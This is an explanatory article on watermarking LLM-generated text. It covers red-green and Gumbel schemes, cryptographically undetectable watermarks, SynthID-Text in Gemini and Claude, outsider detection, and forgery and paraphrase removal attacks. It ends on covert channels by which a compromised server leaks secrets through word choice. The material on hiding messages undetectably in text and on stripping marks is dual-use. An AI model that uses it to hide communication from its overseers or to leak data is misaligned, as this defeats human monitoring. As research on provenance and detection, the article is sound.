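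When a model reasons at length before answering, the company can watermark both the reasoning and the answer, or only the answer. Rieff and colleagues tested four such models, including Qwen-3.5-27B, released in February 2026. Marking both parts at δ = 5 made the output 36% to 69% longer, as the models kept returning to points they had already settled, and made the terminology less precise. Part of the gain in detectability came from the extra length. Marking only the final answer caused no measurable harm, but it leaves the reasoning without a watermark.

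These figures come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, because outside researchers generally can't add a watermark to a closed model. The watermark degraded small models more than large ones, and medical models more than general-purpose models of similar size. The effect on the largest commercial models may therefore be smaller, but nobody has published a comparable test of them.

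### What an outsider can see

A biased watermark can escape an outsider's notice if its random choices are fresh at every step. The red-green scheme reuses its choices, because the same preceding token always produces the same split of the vocabulary into green and red. Suppose a model normally uses "big" and "large" equally often after "a", and the key makes "big" green and "large" red there. With δ = 2, the model then chooses "big" over "large" there 88% of the time, in every text it writes. Someone who knew the normal rate would need only about 21 instances of either word after "a" to detect the change at a false positive rate of one in a thousand.

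Outsiders rarely know the normal rate, since the company doesn't offer an unmarked copy of the model for comparison. But they can look for a watermark by testing how the model's preference between two words changes with the token just before them. In an ordinary model, an irrelevant change to that token shouldn't shift the preference sharply. Under a red-green watermark it does, and the shift stays the same when the earlier text changes.

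In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues built a statistical test based on this difference. It uses about 9,000 short answers, 100 for each of 90 variations of a request, and cost less than $3 on average at the time. They tried it on seven open models with eight versions of the red-green watermark. Based on the median result of repeated runs, the test found all eight versions on six of the models and six versions on the seventh, Qwen2-7B. Single runs were less reliable in some settings. On Llama 2 13B, the test missed one of the weaker versions in almost half of the runs. On unmarked models, it wrongly reported a watermark in at most 5% of runs, which is the error rate it allows.

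Basing the split on several preceding tokens makes repeated contexts rarer in ordinary text, but the test still worked, because an outsider can ask for text that repeats the same contexts. It also worked when the key was chosen at random from three, and when the watermark was switched off for every second request. The outsider can estimate δ from the same answers.

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) proposes keeping one fixed split for the whole text, which makes the watermark provably twice as resistant to edits. A fixed split should also make the watermark easier for outsiders to notice, since the same words are then too common whatever comes before them.

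An outsider can use the test to find out whether a model has a watermark, but not whether a particular essay came from that model. The key holder can determine that from a few hundred tokens of the essay, provided the model had enough choice of words when writing it. Gloaguen and colleagues ran their outsider's test on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no evidence of a red-green watermark in any of them.

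## The Gumbel watermark and undetectable watermarks

The red-green watermark changes how often words appear. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed a watermark that keeps every token's normal probability and instead replaces the random numbers the software uses to choose tokens. Later schemes developed this idea into watermarks that no outsider with a realistic amount of computing power should be able to detect.

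### How the Gumbel rule picks a token

*Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) describes the Gumbel scheme. As in the red-green scheme, the software hashes a secret key together with the preceding text, for example the last three tokens. The hash seeds a random number generator that gives each token in the vocabulary a number U between 0 and 1. A token with probability p gets the score U^(1/p), and the software writes the token with the highest score.

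In the earlier four-word example, suppose the key produces these numbers after "She opened the":

| Token | Probability | Key number U | Score U^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| letter | 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| box | 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| window | 1/8 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

The software writes "letter". "Window" has a higher key number, but its lower probability gives it a larger exponent, which lowers its score. The software can choose an unlikely token only if that token's key number is very close to 1.

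The rule still chooses each token with exactly its original probability. For a random U, −ln(U)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of p, and the token with the shortest wait has the highest score. When independent events have rates that add up to 1, the event with rate p comes first with probability p, so "door" is chosen half the time and "box" an eighth of the time. The name "Gumbel" comes from an equivalent form of the rule, which adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability.

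Like the red-green detector, this one needs only the key and the text. It recomputes the numbers and looks up V, the number assigned to each token in the text. In text written without the key, V is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. In marked text, V tends to be higher because a high number helps a token win. For a token of probability p, V averages 1/(1 + p), which is 0.67 for "door", 0.80 for "letter" and 0.89 for "box" or "window". A token with a probability of 1 wins whatever its number is, so it provides no evidence.

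Aaronson's detector adds up ln(1/(1 − V)) over the text's tokens. The sum grows by an average of 1 per token in unmarked text and 1.95 in marked text from the four-word example. At that rate, a typical marked text passes the threshold that gives a false positive rate of one in a thousand after about 16 tokens.

### How much text the detector needs

Most tokens in real text leave the model less choice than this. Aaronson proved that his detector works with on the order of log(1/δ)/H² tokens, where H is the average entropy per token in nats and δ is the acceptable error rate. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the text needed. This is because the average evidence per token is at least roughly proportional to H, so the total grows with H times the number of tokens, while the random variation grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

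In *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) asked how well any distortion-free watermark could do. In the best possible scheme, the key selects one complete text in advance, the model writes it, and the detector flags only that text. A false alarm is unlikely if the text was improbable. A text of n tokens has a probability of very roughly e^(−nH), so the length needed for detection grows almost in proportion to 1/H. For independent tokens, Huang and colleagues prove that the exact order is log(1/H)/H, but Lattimore points out that they don't reach it with a simple, practical watermark.

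Lattimore gets close to it by keeping Aaronson's watermark and changing only the detector, which now adds up 1/√(1 − V), with a cap on the largest values. This score gives much more weight to numbers very close to 1, where the numbers of rare tokens fall in marked text. A token with a 1% probability scores 17.7 on average before the cap, compared with 2 for a token in unmarked text. Under Aaronson's score, the averages are 5.2 and 1. Lattimore also argues that no detector that adds up light-tailed scores, as Aaronson's does, can improve on the order of 1/H².

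If every token is a choice between one word with a probability of 99% and another with 1%, the entropy is 0.056 nats per token. Each factor below must be multiplied by ln(1/δ), which is 6.9 for an error rate δ of one in a thousand.

| Result | Leading factor | Value | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's detector | 1/H² | 319 | A constant |
| Huang and colleagues' optimum | ln(1/H)/H | 51 | A constant |
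| Lattimore's detector, alternative of probability β | 1/[β(1 − β)] | 101 | A constant and a factor of ln n |

These values show how the text needed grows as entropy falls, but they are not token counts. A direct calculation for Aaronson's detector gives about 4,200 tokens for a typical text at a false positive rate of one in a thousand, almost twice the 2,200 or so from 319 × 6.9. The missing ln n is about 8 for a text of a few thousand tokens, which is more than the threefold gap between 319 and 101, so we can't tell from the formulas alone which detector is better here. If the alternative has a probability of only 0.01%, the values are about 959,000 and 10,000, and ln n is too small to close the gap.

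The factor of 101 arises because a text made up entirely of the likely word looks the same under almost every key, so the detector needs a text that contains a rare word. The chance that n tokens contain no rare word is 0.99ⁿ. Huang and colleagues' exact formula for the best possible test implies that, in this example, any watermark needs at least 619 tokens to keep both error rates at or below one in a thousand.

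Lattimore also proves a lower bound for any detector that doesn't know the model. The bound matches the new detector's performance up to logarithmic factors, assuming that the next-token distributions are drawn independently from a source that favours no particular word. In brief tests, the new detector beat Aaronson's only on artificial examples and did slightly worse on real language. Lattimore suspects that the extra logarithm or the constants explain the weaker results on real language.

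A detector that can guess which tokens could have been different could gain much more. Suppose one token in a hundred is a fair coin flip and the rest are fixed. A detector that counts every token needs on the order of 100², or 10,000, tokens, because the fixed tokens add noise. If a small model identifies the fixed tokens, the detector can skip them and needs only on the order of 100 tokens of text.

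### Gumbel, HeavyWater, SimplexWater and red-green compared

*HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) changes both the watermark and the detector. The method gives each token a score that depends on the key, then couples the choice of token to the key so that the average score is as high as possible without changing any token's overall probability. The Gumbel watermark is the special case where the scores come from a Gumbel distribution. HeavyWater draws them from a lognormal distribution, which has a heavier tail and so rewards rare tokens more.

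SimplexWater uses only the scores 0 and 1, like the red and green lists. The scores come from an error-correcting code in which any two tokens have different scores under about half of the possible key values. Tsur and colleagues proved that when one token has at least half the probability, no distortion-free watermark with two score values does better in the worst case. About 90% of the next-token distributions they measured in Llama and Mistral models met this condition. The best guaranteed rise in the average score is small, about (1 − λ)/2, where λ is the probability of the most likely token. When λ is 0.9, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and z reaches 4 only after 1,600 tokens.

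They tested the watermarks on four sets of 200 prompts. In each cell below, the first figure is the quality score, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The second is −log₁₀ p, where p is the probability that unmarked text would score as high on the watermark test, so a value of 3 means one in a thousand. The quality scores for unmarked text are calculated from the percentage changes that Tsur and colleagues report.

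| Watermark | Long answers | Recall of facts | Understanding of concepts | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 5.5 | 30.5 | 26.4 |
| Gumbel | 21.2, 8.0 | 5.7, 1.1 | 33.4, 0.4 | 25.7, 3.2 |
| HeavyWater | 21.5, 8.1 | 5.7, 1.6 | 32.6, 0.3 | 25.7, 3.5 |
| SimplexWater | 21.9, 5.0 | 5.7, 1.0 | 31.5, 0.9 | 25.9, 2.7 |
| Red-green, δ = 1 | 21.3, 1.5 | 5.4, 0.5 | 33.0, 0.2 | 25.9, 1.0 |
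| Red-green, δ = 3 | 21.2, 7.1 | 5.8, 0.9 | 33.8, 0.3 | 25.7, 3.8 |

Detectability depended more on the task than on the watermark. Every watermark except the weak red-green one was easy to detect in long answers, and none was reliably detectable in answers to factual questions, where p was never below 0.02. HeavyWater was only slightly easier to detect than Gumbel, and the stronger red-green watermark was easier to detect than both in news summaries. The quality scores show no clear difference between the schemes. Several watermarks appear to improve the model's understanding of concepts by 7% to 11%, but this is presumably chance or a quirk of the measure. HeavyWater and SimplexWater increased generation time by about 30%, compared with about 10% for Gumbel and red-green.

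### What repeated seeds do to the distortion-free claim

In most of these tests, Tsur and colleagues gave every token a fresh seed from a counter. A deployed Gumbel watermark usually takes its seed from the preceding tokens, so its key numbers repeat whenever the context repeats, as the red and green lists do. The proof that each token keeps its normal probability depends on the numbers being new and random each time, but they are neither when the key is fixed and the context repeats.

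*SimpleMark* (2026) uses an extreme case to show how little an average over keys can guarantee. Suppose a model should choose evenly among N texts, but each key makes it write one particular text every time. Averaged over all keys, each text is still equally likely. But the key holder can recognise the output almost with certainty, and an outsider can detect the problem by asking twice and getting the same text both times.

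The Gumbel watermark has a milder form of this fault. Bahri and Wieting (2024), in *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*, note that it allows only one possible response to each prompt. They measured the effect with Mistral-7B-Instruct on 5,233 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared each response with the one Mistral gives when it always picks the most probable token. In a second comparison, Gemini first picked the best of three responses. The detection score is the percentage chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, for texts of 25 to 250 tokens.

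| Sampling method | Perplexity | Wins, one response | Wins, best of three | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 3.50 | 49.6% | 65.3% | – |
| Gumbel | 2.81 | 45.3% | 45.3% | 97.9 |
| Red-green, δ = 2 | 3.69 | 47.9% | 64.1% | 97.0 |
| Red-green, δ = 3 | 4.67 | 41.5% | 58.4% | 99.3 |
| Long key sequence | 3.55 | 50.3% | 67.3% | 87.8 |
| Bahri and Wieting, 16 candidates | 3.20 | 47.7% | 64.5% | 97.7 |

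A user who asks for three responses with the Gumbel watermark gets the same one three times, so choosing the best gains nothing. On this measure the Gumbel watermark, which is supposedly distortion-free, did worse than both red-green watermarks. The perplexity of its text is also well below that of ordinary sampling, although the two should match if the text followed the model's distribution.

Bahri and Wieting's own scheme restores most of the variety. At each step, the software samples 16 candidate tokens as usual and uses the key to choose among them. These candidates vary from one response to the next, and detection is only slightly weaker.

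Repetition can also occur within a single text. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) found in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* that requests such as "Give me a list of 20 movies" made the bias from hashing easy to see. Each line of a list begins in much the same way, so the same key numbers recur and favour the same words. Hashing more of the preceding tokens makes repeats rarer, but then changing any one of those tokens destroys the watermark evidence from the token that follows them.

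"Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models" replaces the hash with one long sequence of secret random numbers. For each response, the software starts at a random point in the sequence and uses one element per token. A single response has exactly the model's distribution, and so do several responses together if their stretches of the sequence don't overlap. The detector has to try every starting point, so a longer sequence makes detection slower. On OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, 35 tokens were enough for a p-value of 0.01 even after random edits to 40% to 50% of the tokens. Responses from the instruction-following model Alpaca-7B had less entropy. Their median length was around 100 tokens, and only about a quarter of them reached that p-value.

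A proof about each sampling step may not guarantee the quality of the finished text either. In *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Bagchi, Bhimaraju and colleagues (2025) applied the Gumbel rule to LLaDA, a diffusion language model, and proved that every step keeps the model's distribution. Their detector found 96.0% of the marked texts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unmarked ones. But the average score from a GPT-4 judge fell from 8.3 to 7.6 out of 10, while a red-green watermark with 94.0% detection scored 8.0. Their software seeds the random numbers by position in the text and reuses them at each diffusion step, which may explain the lower score.

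### A watermark that no efficient outsider can detect

Cryptographers have a stricter standard, called undetectability. A watermark is undetectable if an outsider running an efficient program cannot tell the marked model from the original, even after sending any number of prompts and choosing each one based on the earlier answers. *SoK* (2024), a review of watermarks for AI-generated content, explains that this is possible only against outsiders with limited computing power. Undetectability also guarantees quality, because any efficient program that could measure a drop in quality could also be used to detect the watermark.

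Christ, Gunn and Zamir published such a scheme in 2023. Huang and colleagues describe its algorithm for a model that writes one bit at a time, which covers ordinary models if the software spells each token as a string of bits:

1. The software samples normally at first and adds up how surprising its choices are, as −log₂ of the probability of each bit it writes.
2. When the total reaches a threshold, it uses the text so far and the key to generate a fresh random-looking number u for every later bit.
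3. It writes a 1 if u is no larger than the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise.
4. The detector adds ln(1/u) for every 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for every 0. It doesn't know where the marking began, so it tries each possible starting point.

Unmarked text scores an average of 1 per bit. Watermarked text averages exactly 1 plus the entropy of the bit in nats, so a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 averages about 1.69, while a completely predictable bit still averages 1.

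The unmarked opening prevents repeated seeds. If its surprise adds up to 40 bits, any particular opening has a probability of at most about one in a trillion, and an outsider would need about a million responses to the same prompt to see one twice. A threshold of 128 bits raises that to about 2⁶⁴ responses, but it also leaves a longer stretch with no watermark. At the 0.67 bits per token that Pang and Bai measured for Llama3, 128 bits take about 190 tokens, which is longer than many chatbot answers.

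Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. According to *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024), Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that an undetectable watermark can mark only text with a certain minimum entropy. Their scheme is also fragile, because changing one token in the block that supplies the seed breaks the mark in the next block, as Kuditipudi and colleagues note.

Security depends on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient program can tell from random numbers without its key. Such functions exist if one-way functions exist, which Hopper and colleagues also had to assume for steganography. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) similarly proves its single-bit watermark undetectable by showing that anyone who detected it could also break a pseudorandom generator.

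In 2024 Gloaguen and colleagues noted that nobody had tested Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme experimentally, and that slow generation might make it impractical. As a compromise, they suggested switching off the Gumbel and red-green watermarks whenever the last few tokens had too little entropy. This makes the watermarks harder for outsiders to detect, but also weaker.

### Pseudorandom codes and the attacks on them

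A watermark that survives editing can't depend on an intact block of text. Christ and Gunn's *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) replaces the software's random numbers with a string from a pseudorandom code. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after some bits have changed. A pseudorandom code does this with strings that look random to anyone without the key.

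Suppose the model gives the next bit a 90% chance of being 1. If the code bit is 1, the software always writes 1. If the code bit is 0, it writes 1 only 80% of the time. Code bits are 0 and 1 equally often, so the overall chance of writing 1 stays at 90%. The written bit matches the code bit 60% of the time, compared with 100% when the model gives 0 and 1 equal chances and 50% when the model makes the next bit certain.

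The key in Christ and Gunn's construction is a list of secret checks. Each check names a few positions in the string, and the number of 1s at those positions should be even. Random text passes half of the checks. If each bit matches the code 90% of the time, a check on three positions passes 75.6% of the time, and the detector needs about 60 checks to reach z = 4. At 60%, a check passes 50.4% of the time, and the detector needs about 250,000 checks.

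The security of these checks depends on the assumed difficulty of two problems. Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the problem of solving a system of equations in bits when some of the answers are wrong. Planted XOR is the problem of detecting a few sparse checks hidden in otherwise random data. Christ and Gunn prove security either from the assumption that both problems are hard, or from the stronger assumption about LPN alone that it is hard even for algorithms with a large, subexponential running time.

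Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* that the codes are much weaker at practical sizes than the proofs might suggest, though they did not refute either assumption. They studied the public-key version, in which anyone can add the mark but only the holder of the secret key is supposed to detect it. Under some settings, their attacks detected the watermark with about 2²² (four million) operations. One attack exploits a flaw in how the software generates keys, and nearly every key was weak when each check used three or four positions.

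A better way of generating keys would fix that flaw, but an attack that removes the watermark is harder to prevent. Wang and colleagues calculate that resisting it at the usual 128-bit security standard would take a code of more than 2²⁴ bits (about 17 million), whereas they put the longest language model output at 2¹⁵ tokens (about 33,000). When they added the watermark to a DeepSeek model, the original detector couldn't find it at all, because text of reasonable quality had too little entropy.

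A newer design starts from Reed–Solomon error-correcting codes. The key shuffles the positions of the symbols and relabels the symbols at each position. Security depends on a newer assumption, the permuted Reed–Solomon conjecture, that the shuffled codes look random once they contain some noise.

Liu and Sakzad (2026) tested it in *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* by counting the positions at which two responses agree. Shuffling and relabelling don't change that number. Two different Reed–Solomon strings can agree in only a limited number of places, so high counts are slightly rarer than they would be by chance. An outsider with enough responses can detect this difference.

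For 300-word responses from GPT-2 or Llama-2-7B, the attack needs between 2²⁹ and 2⁵⁸ responses under the same key (about 540 million to 290 quadrillion). The attacker must also know which of the model's choices carry code bits. Raising the requirement to 2¹²⁸ would take responses of about 1,000 to 1,600 words from GPT-2 and 3,500 to 4,400 from Llama-2-7B. The conjecture concerns how the work needed for an attack grows as the code gets longer, and the work for this attack grows too fast to contradict it. The low end of 2²⁹ responses is far below the usual security standard, but it is still a great deal of text for an outsider to collect.

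### From a one-bit mark to a message

All of these watermarks can carry more than the fact that a model wrote the text. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (2026) mentions user or model identifiers as possible contents, and requires that nobody can read them from the text alone or the key-generated numbers alone.

As with steganography, the entropy of the text limits how much information a watermark can carry. *Distributional Information Embedding* (2025) proves this for distortion-free watermarks on independent tokens, and *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) treats entropy as the scarce resource for any watermark that is undetectable without the key.

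The simplest way to send a message is to give each possible message its own key, as in the earlier example with 1,024 customers. The table shows the text length this requires for the Gumbel watermark in the four-word example, with an overall false positive rate of one in a thousand. As before, about half of the marked texts would score below the detection threshold at these lengths.

| Message | Keys to try | Tokens needed | Payload, bits per token |
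|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of the mark only | 1 | 16 | – |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 63 | 0.32 |

Sending ten more bits takes about 24 more tokens. A perfect steganographic scheme could send 20 bits in about 12 tokens of the same text, at the full 1.75 bits per token. The watermark needs about five times as many tokens because its reader has neither the model nor the prompt and must also rule out text that carries no message.

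Trying every key soon becomes impractical, since each extra bit doubles the work. Instead, the software can send the message one bit at a time by feeding the next bit into the hash along with the key. A 0 and a 1 produce unrelated sets of numbers, so the reader computes both sets and keeps the bit whose numbers are higher than expected by chance. In the four-word example, getting each bit right 99% of the time takes about 16 tokens per bit, a payload of only 0.06 bits per token. The work now grows in proportion to the message's length, but a 20-bit message takes 320 tokens instead of 63.

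Zamir used this kind of construction in 2024 to extend the undetectable watermark to messages of any length. The software can run the reader's decoding procedure on its own output, so it can detect when the reader would get a bit wrong and correct the mistake later in the text. Someone without the key still can't tell the responses from those of the original model.

Pseudorandom codes can also carry messages. Christ and Gunn give a version whose payload is a fixed fraction of the code's length, so the message can grow in proportion to the text. The fraction has to be small if the model's choices are predictable or the message must survive editing, because the code then uses most of its bits to correct errors.

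## SynthID-Text in a deployed chatbot

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text was the first text watermark to run in a chatbot with millions of users. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it for the Gemini app and website that May. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* that October, describes the method and reports how users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers in an experiment with about 20 million responses.

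### How tournament sampling works

Like the Gumbel watermark, SynthID-Text hashes a secret key with the preceding tokens, usually the last four. The hash gives every token in the vocabulary a random bit for each round of a knockout tournament. The software draws candidates from the model's next-token distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher bit for that round advances, and ties are broken at random. The software outputs the token that wins the final round.

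In the earlier four-word example, suppose the key gives these bits after "She opened the":

| Token | Model's probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Chance of winning with this key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 35.5% |
| letter | 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 34.7% |
| box | 12.5% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 23.1% |
| window | 12.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.7% |

Three rounds need eight candidates. Suppose the software draws "door" four times, "letter" twice, and "box" and "window" once each:

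| Round | Matches | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | door–letter, door–door, box–door, letter–window | letter, door, box, letter |
| 2 | letter–door, box–letter | door, box |
| 3 | door–box | box, on a coin toss |

The software writes "box", whose bits are 1, 1 and 0. The simplest detector uses the key to recompute the bits of every token in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, while marked text averages higher because a 1 helps a token win.

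Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would take about a billion (2³⁰) candidates for every token. Software can instead calculate each token's chance of winning directly. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula for each round. If the tokens with a 1 have a total probability of r, the round multiplies their probabilities by 2 − r and all the others by 1 − r. In round 1 above, r is 3/8, so "letter" rises from 25% to 41% and "door" falls from 50% to 31%.

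SynthID-Text with 30 rounds slowed text generation by 0.57% on Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, compared with 0.26% for the Gumbel watermark and 0.28% for the red-green watermark.

### Preserving the distribution or strengthening the mark

When each match has two tokens, the watermark leaves every token's probability unchanged on average over the keys. Both tokens are drawn from the same distribution and the key is equally likely to favour either, so the winner follows that distribution too.

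Putting three or more tokens in each match strengthens the signal but distorts the text. Suppose "door" takes two of the three places in a match and "box" takes the third. "Door" should win two-thirds of the time, but its two copies share the same bit. "Door" has the higher bit a quarter of the time and wins, and has the lower bit a quarter of the time and loses. The other half of the time the bits tie, and "door" wins two-thirds of those matches. Its overall chance of winning is therefore 58% instead of 67%, so less likely words appear too often.

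Google chose the distribution-preserving setting for Gemini. To preserve the distribution of a whole response and not just of each token, the software watermarks the token after a given run of four tokens only the first time that run occurs in the response, and samples normally after any repeat. This avoids the repeated bias that Kuditipudi and colleagues saw in lists of films.

The software can also store runs of tokens from earlier responses, but that leaves fewer tokens to mark and takes more computation. By default it doesn't store them, so several answers to the same prompt are less varied than unwatermarked ones. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text balances variety and detectability better than the Gumbel scheme. For fixed key numbers, the Gumbel rule always produces the same word, whereas after three rounds of the tournament "door", "letter" and "box" still have a reasonable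 chance of being chosen. Adding more rounds reduces this variety.

### What 20 million responses showed

In the live experiment, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Users could give any answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

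The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates are both shares of all ratings, so they amount to one measurement, and its precision depends on the number of ratings. Suppose users rated 1% of the responses and 70% of those ratings were thumbs-up. Each group would then have about 100,000 ratings, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly ±0.4 percentage points. Even if users had rated every response, it would still be ±0.04 points. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the watermark improved the answers, but it does rule out a large drop in how much users liked them.

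The ratings can't rule out rare damage. In the 1% scenario, a watermark that spoiled one good answer in 500 would lower the thumbs-up rate by less than the margin of error. Users rate only what they notice, so they might have missed the wrong dates and numbers that Ye and colleagues found with the red-green watermark, although a watermark that preserves the distribution shouldn't add such errors. Because each thumb refers to a single response, the ratings don't measure the loss of variety between responses.

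Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which people compared marked and unmarked answers from Gemma 7B side by side. The answers covered 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. With 3,000 comparisons and no ties, the margin of error would be about 1.8 points, so this test was probably less sensitive than the live one, but its raters judged correctness directly. Perplexity and scores on standard benchmarks did not differ significantly either.

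A chatbot can thus put a hidden signal in millions of conversations without users rating its answers any worse, so good ratings are not evidence that its text is free of hidden signals. The same should hold for a secret message hidden by a scheme with zero KL divergence, even if the message uses nearly all of the text's entropy.

### Detection by length, entropy and temperature

The strength of the mark depends on how often two different tokens meet in a match. If they differ, at least one of them has a 1 three-quarters of the time. If a token meets itself, the winner has a 1 only half the time. The winner's average bit in the first round is therefore

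3/4 − (Σ p²)/4

where Σ p² is the chance that two draws give the same token. Lowering the temperature raises that chance. The table applies the formula to the four-word example and to a nearly certain token. The last column gives the length at which a typical marked text would pass a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, if the detector used only the first round.

| Next-token distribution | Average first-round bit | Tokens needed |
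|---|---|---|
| Four words, temperature 1 | 0.664 | 50 |
| Four words, temperature 0.7 | 0.642 | 67 |
| Four words, temperature 0.5 | 0.608 | 115 |
| One token at 99%, another at 1% | 0.505 | 55,000 |

More rounds add evidence, but each adds less than the one before, because each round reduces the entropy left in the choice of word. For an even choice between two words, the winner's average bit is 0.625 in the first round, 0.609 in the second and 0.597 in the third. A detector can allow for this by giving the early rounds more weight, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) shows that the same decline occurs in every distortion-free watermark built from layers. It proposes making each layer weaker to leave more entropy for the later ones, and reports that this improves detection and robustness.

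Dathathri and colleagues measured detection on two Gemma models and Mistral 7B, at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written answers to ELI5 questions. As the formula predicts, detection improved with longer texts and higher entropy. At the same text length, SynthID-Text's watermark was detected more often than the Gumbel watermark. The gap was largest at low temperatures, where both schemes have few plausible tokens to choose from, and narrowed at higher ones.

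The setting with more than two tokens per match is an alternative to the red-green watermark, since both give up some text quality for a stronger signal. In 200-token texts from Gemma 7B at a temperature of 0.7, SynthID-Text had substantially higher detection rates than the red-green watermark for the same effect on perplexity.

These results come from a detector trained on marked and unmarked text, which estimates the probability that a new text is marked. The open-source version, described in Google's *SynthID* developer documentation, can classify a text as "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain". Leaving uncertain texts unclassified lowers the error rates on the rest. *TextSeal* (2026) instead uses a conventional statistical test, because a false positive could amount to a wrongful accusation and a learned detector's error rate depends on how closely new texts resemble its training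 examples.

### What independent tests found

A statistical test can detect the watermark, although user ratings didn't reveal it. Gloaguen and colleagues applied their test for red-green watermarks to a copy of Gemma 7B that they had marked with SynthID-Text. Over 100 runs, the median p-value was 0.000. The test also works on SynthID-Text because the key's bits, like the red and green lists, repeat whenever the same context recurs in a new response. An outsider has to work out exactly how many preceding tokens make up the context, since a guess that is too high produces repeated runs, which the software leaves unmarked.

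In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) tested how easily an attacker could forge or remove the mark. They counted a forgery as successful if the text was good and a detector with a false positive rate of one in a thousand identified it as marked. An attacker who had learned from 30,000 marked responses succeeded 4% of the time, compared with over 80% for leading red-green schemes. With 90,000 responses, the rate rose to 15%, or 5% against the learned detector.

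Removing the mark was much easier. An off-the-shelf paraphrasing model removed it more than 90% of the time from texts of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 2% and 26% for two red-green schemes. Jovanović and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the use of four preceding tokens, which also makes the watermark hard to forge. If a paraphrase changes 30% of the tokens at random, only about 17% of the five-token runs that the detector relies on survive.

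### Products and detectors in 2026

In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues looked for the watermark in Gemini 1.5 Flash through the API, which developers use to build Gemini into their own products. They found no evidence of it, which was consistent with Google's statement that it watermarked only text from the app and website.

That has since changed. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, a representative first replied that API text had no watermark, then checked with the team and corrected this, saying that text from the API, Google AI Studio and the coding tool Antigravity is all watermarked. The developer who asked had already inspected a response and its accompanying data and found no sign of a watermark.

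Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form. Google and Anthropic both signed the accompanying code of practice. Massin (2026) announced Google's signing that July in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU from August 2 onwards support marking from the start. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* identifies the method as a version of SynthID-Text.

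Anthropic says its watermark has no practical effect on quality, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). The Next Web (2026) cites the Gemini experiment in support. The proof that tournament sampling preserves the distribution applies to another company's model if the settings are the same, but the users in the experiment rated only Gemini.

A positive result also doesn't prove that Claude was the original author. Claude chooses every word of a translation or summary, so a person's own writing carries the mark once Claude has translated it. Android Authority quotes Anthropic as saying that its key can't show whether a different AI wrote the text, and that detection works poorly on short samples.

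Few people can check for these marks. Google's detection portal accepted text, images and audio when it launched in May 2025, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. Only selected testers could use it then. Google opened the portal to everyone on October 6, 2026, but *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) lists only image, video and audio formats. The portal recognises media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page says Apple will follow.

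A later reply in the forum thread confirms that no public detector exists for text from Gemini's API. The open-source detector works only for people who run their own model and hold its keys. Google is developing text support for a detection service on its cloud platform but has given no release date. Anthropic had not released a detector either when The Next Web reported on its watermark in August.

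## Covert channels and limits on total leakage

A compromised server can leak its owner's secrets through the same word choices that carry a watermark. Computer security researchers have studied such covert channels since the 1970s. They could seldom close every channel, so they learned to measure how fast information escapes and to limit the rate.

### The confinement problem

The confinement problem is how to run a program so that it can't leak the data it processes. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs another person's program on private data. The customer can use wrong results as evidence for a complaint, but will probably never know if the program passes the data to that person.

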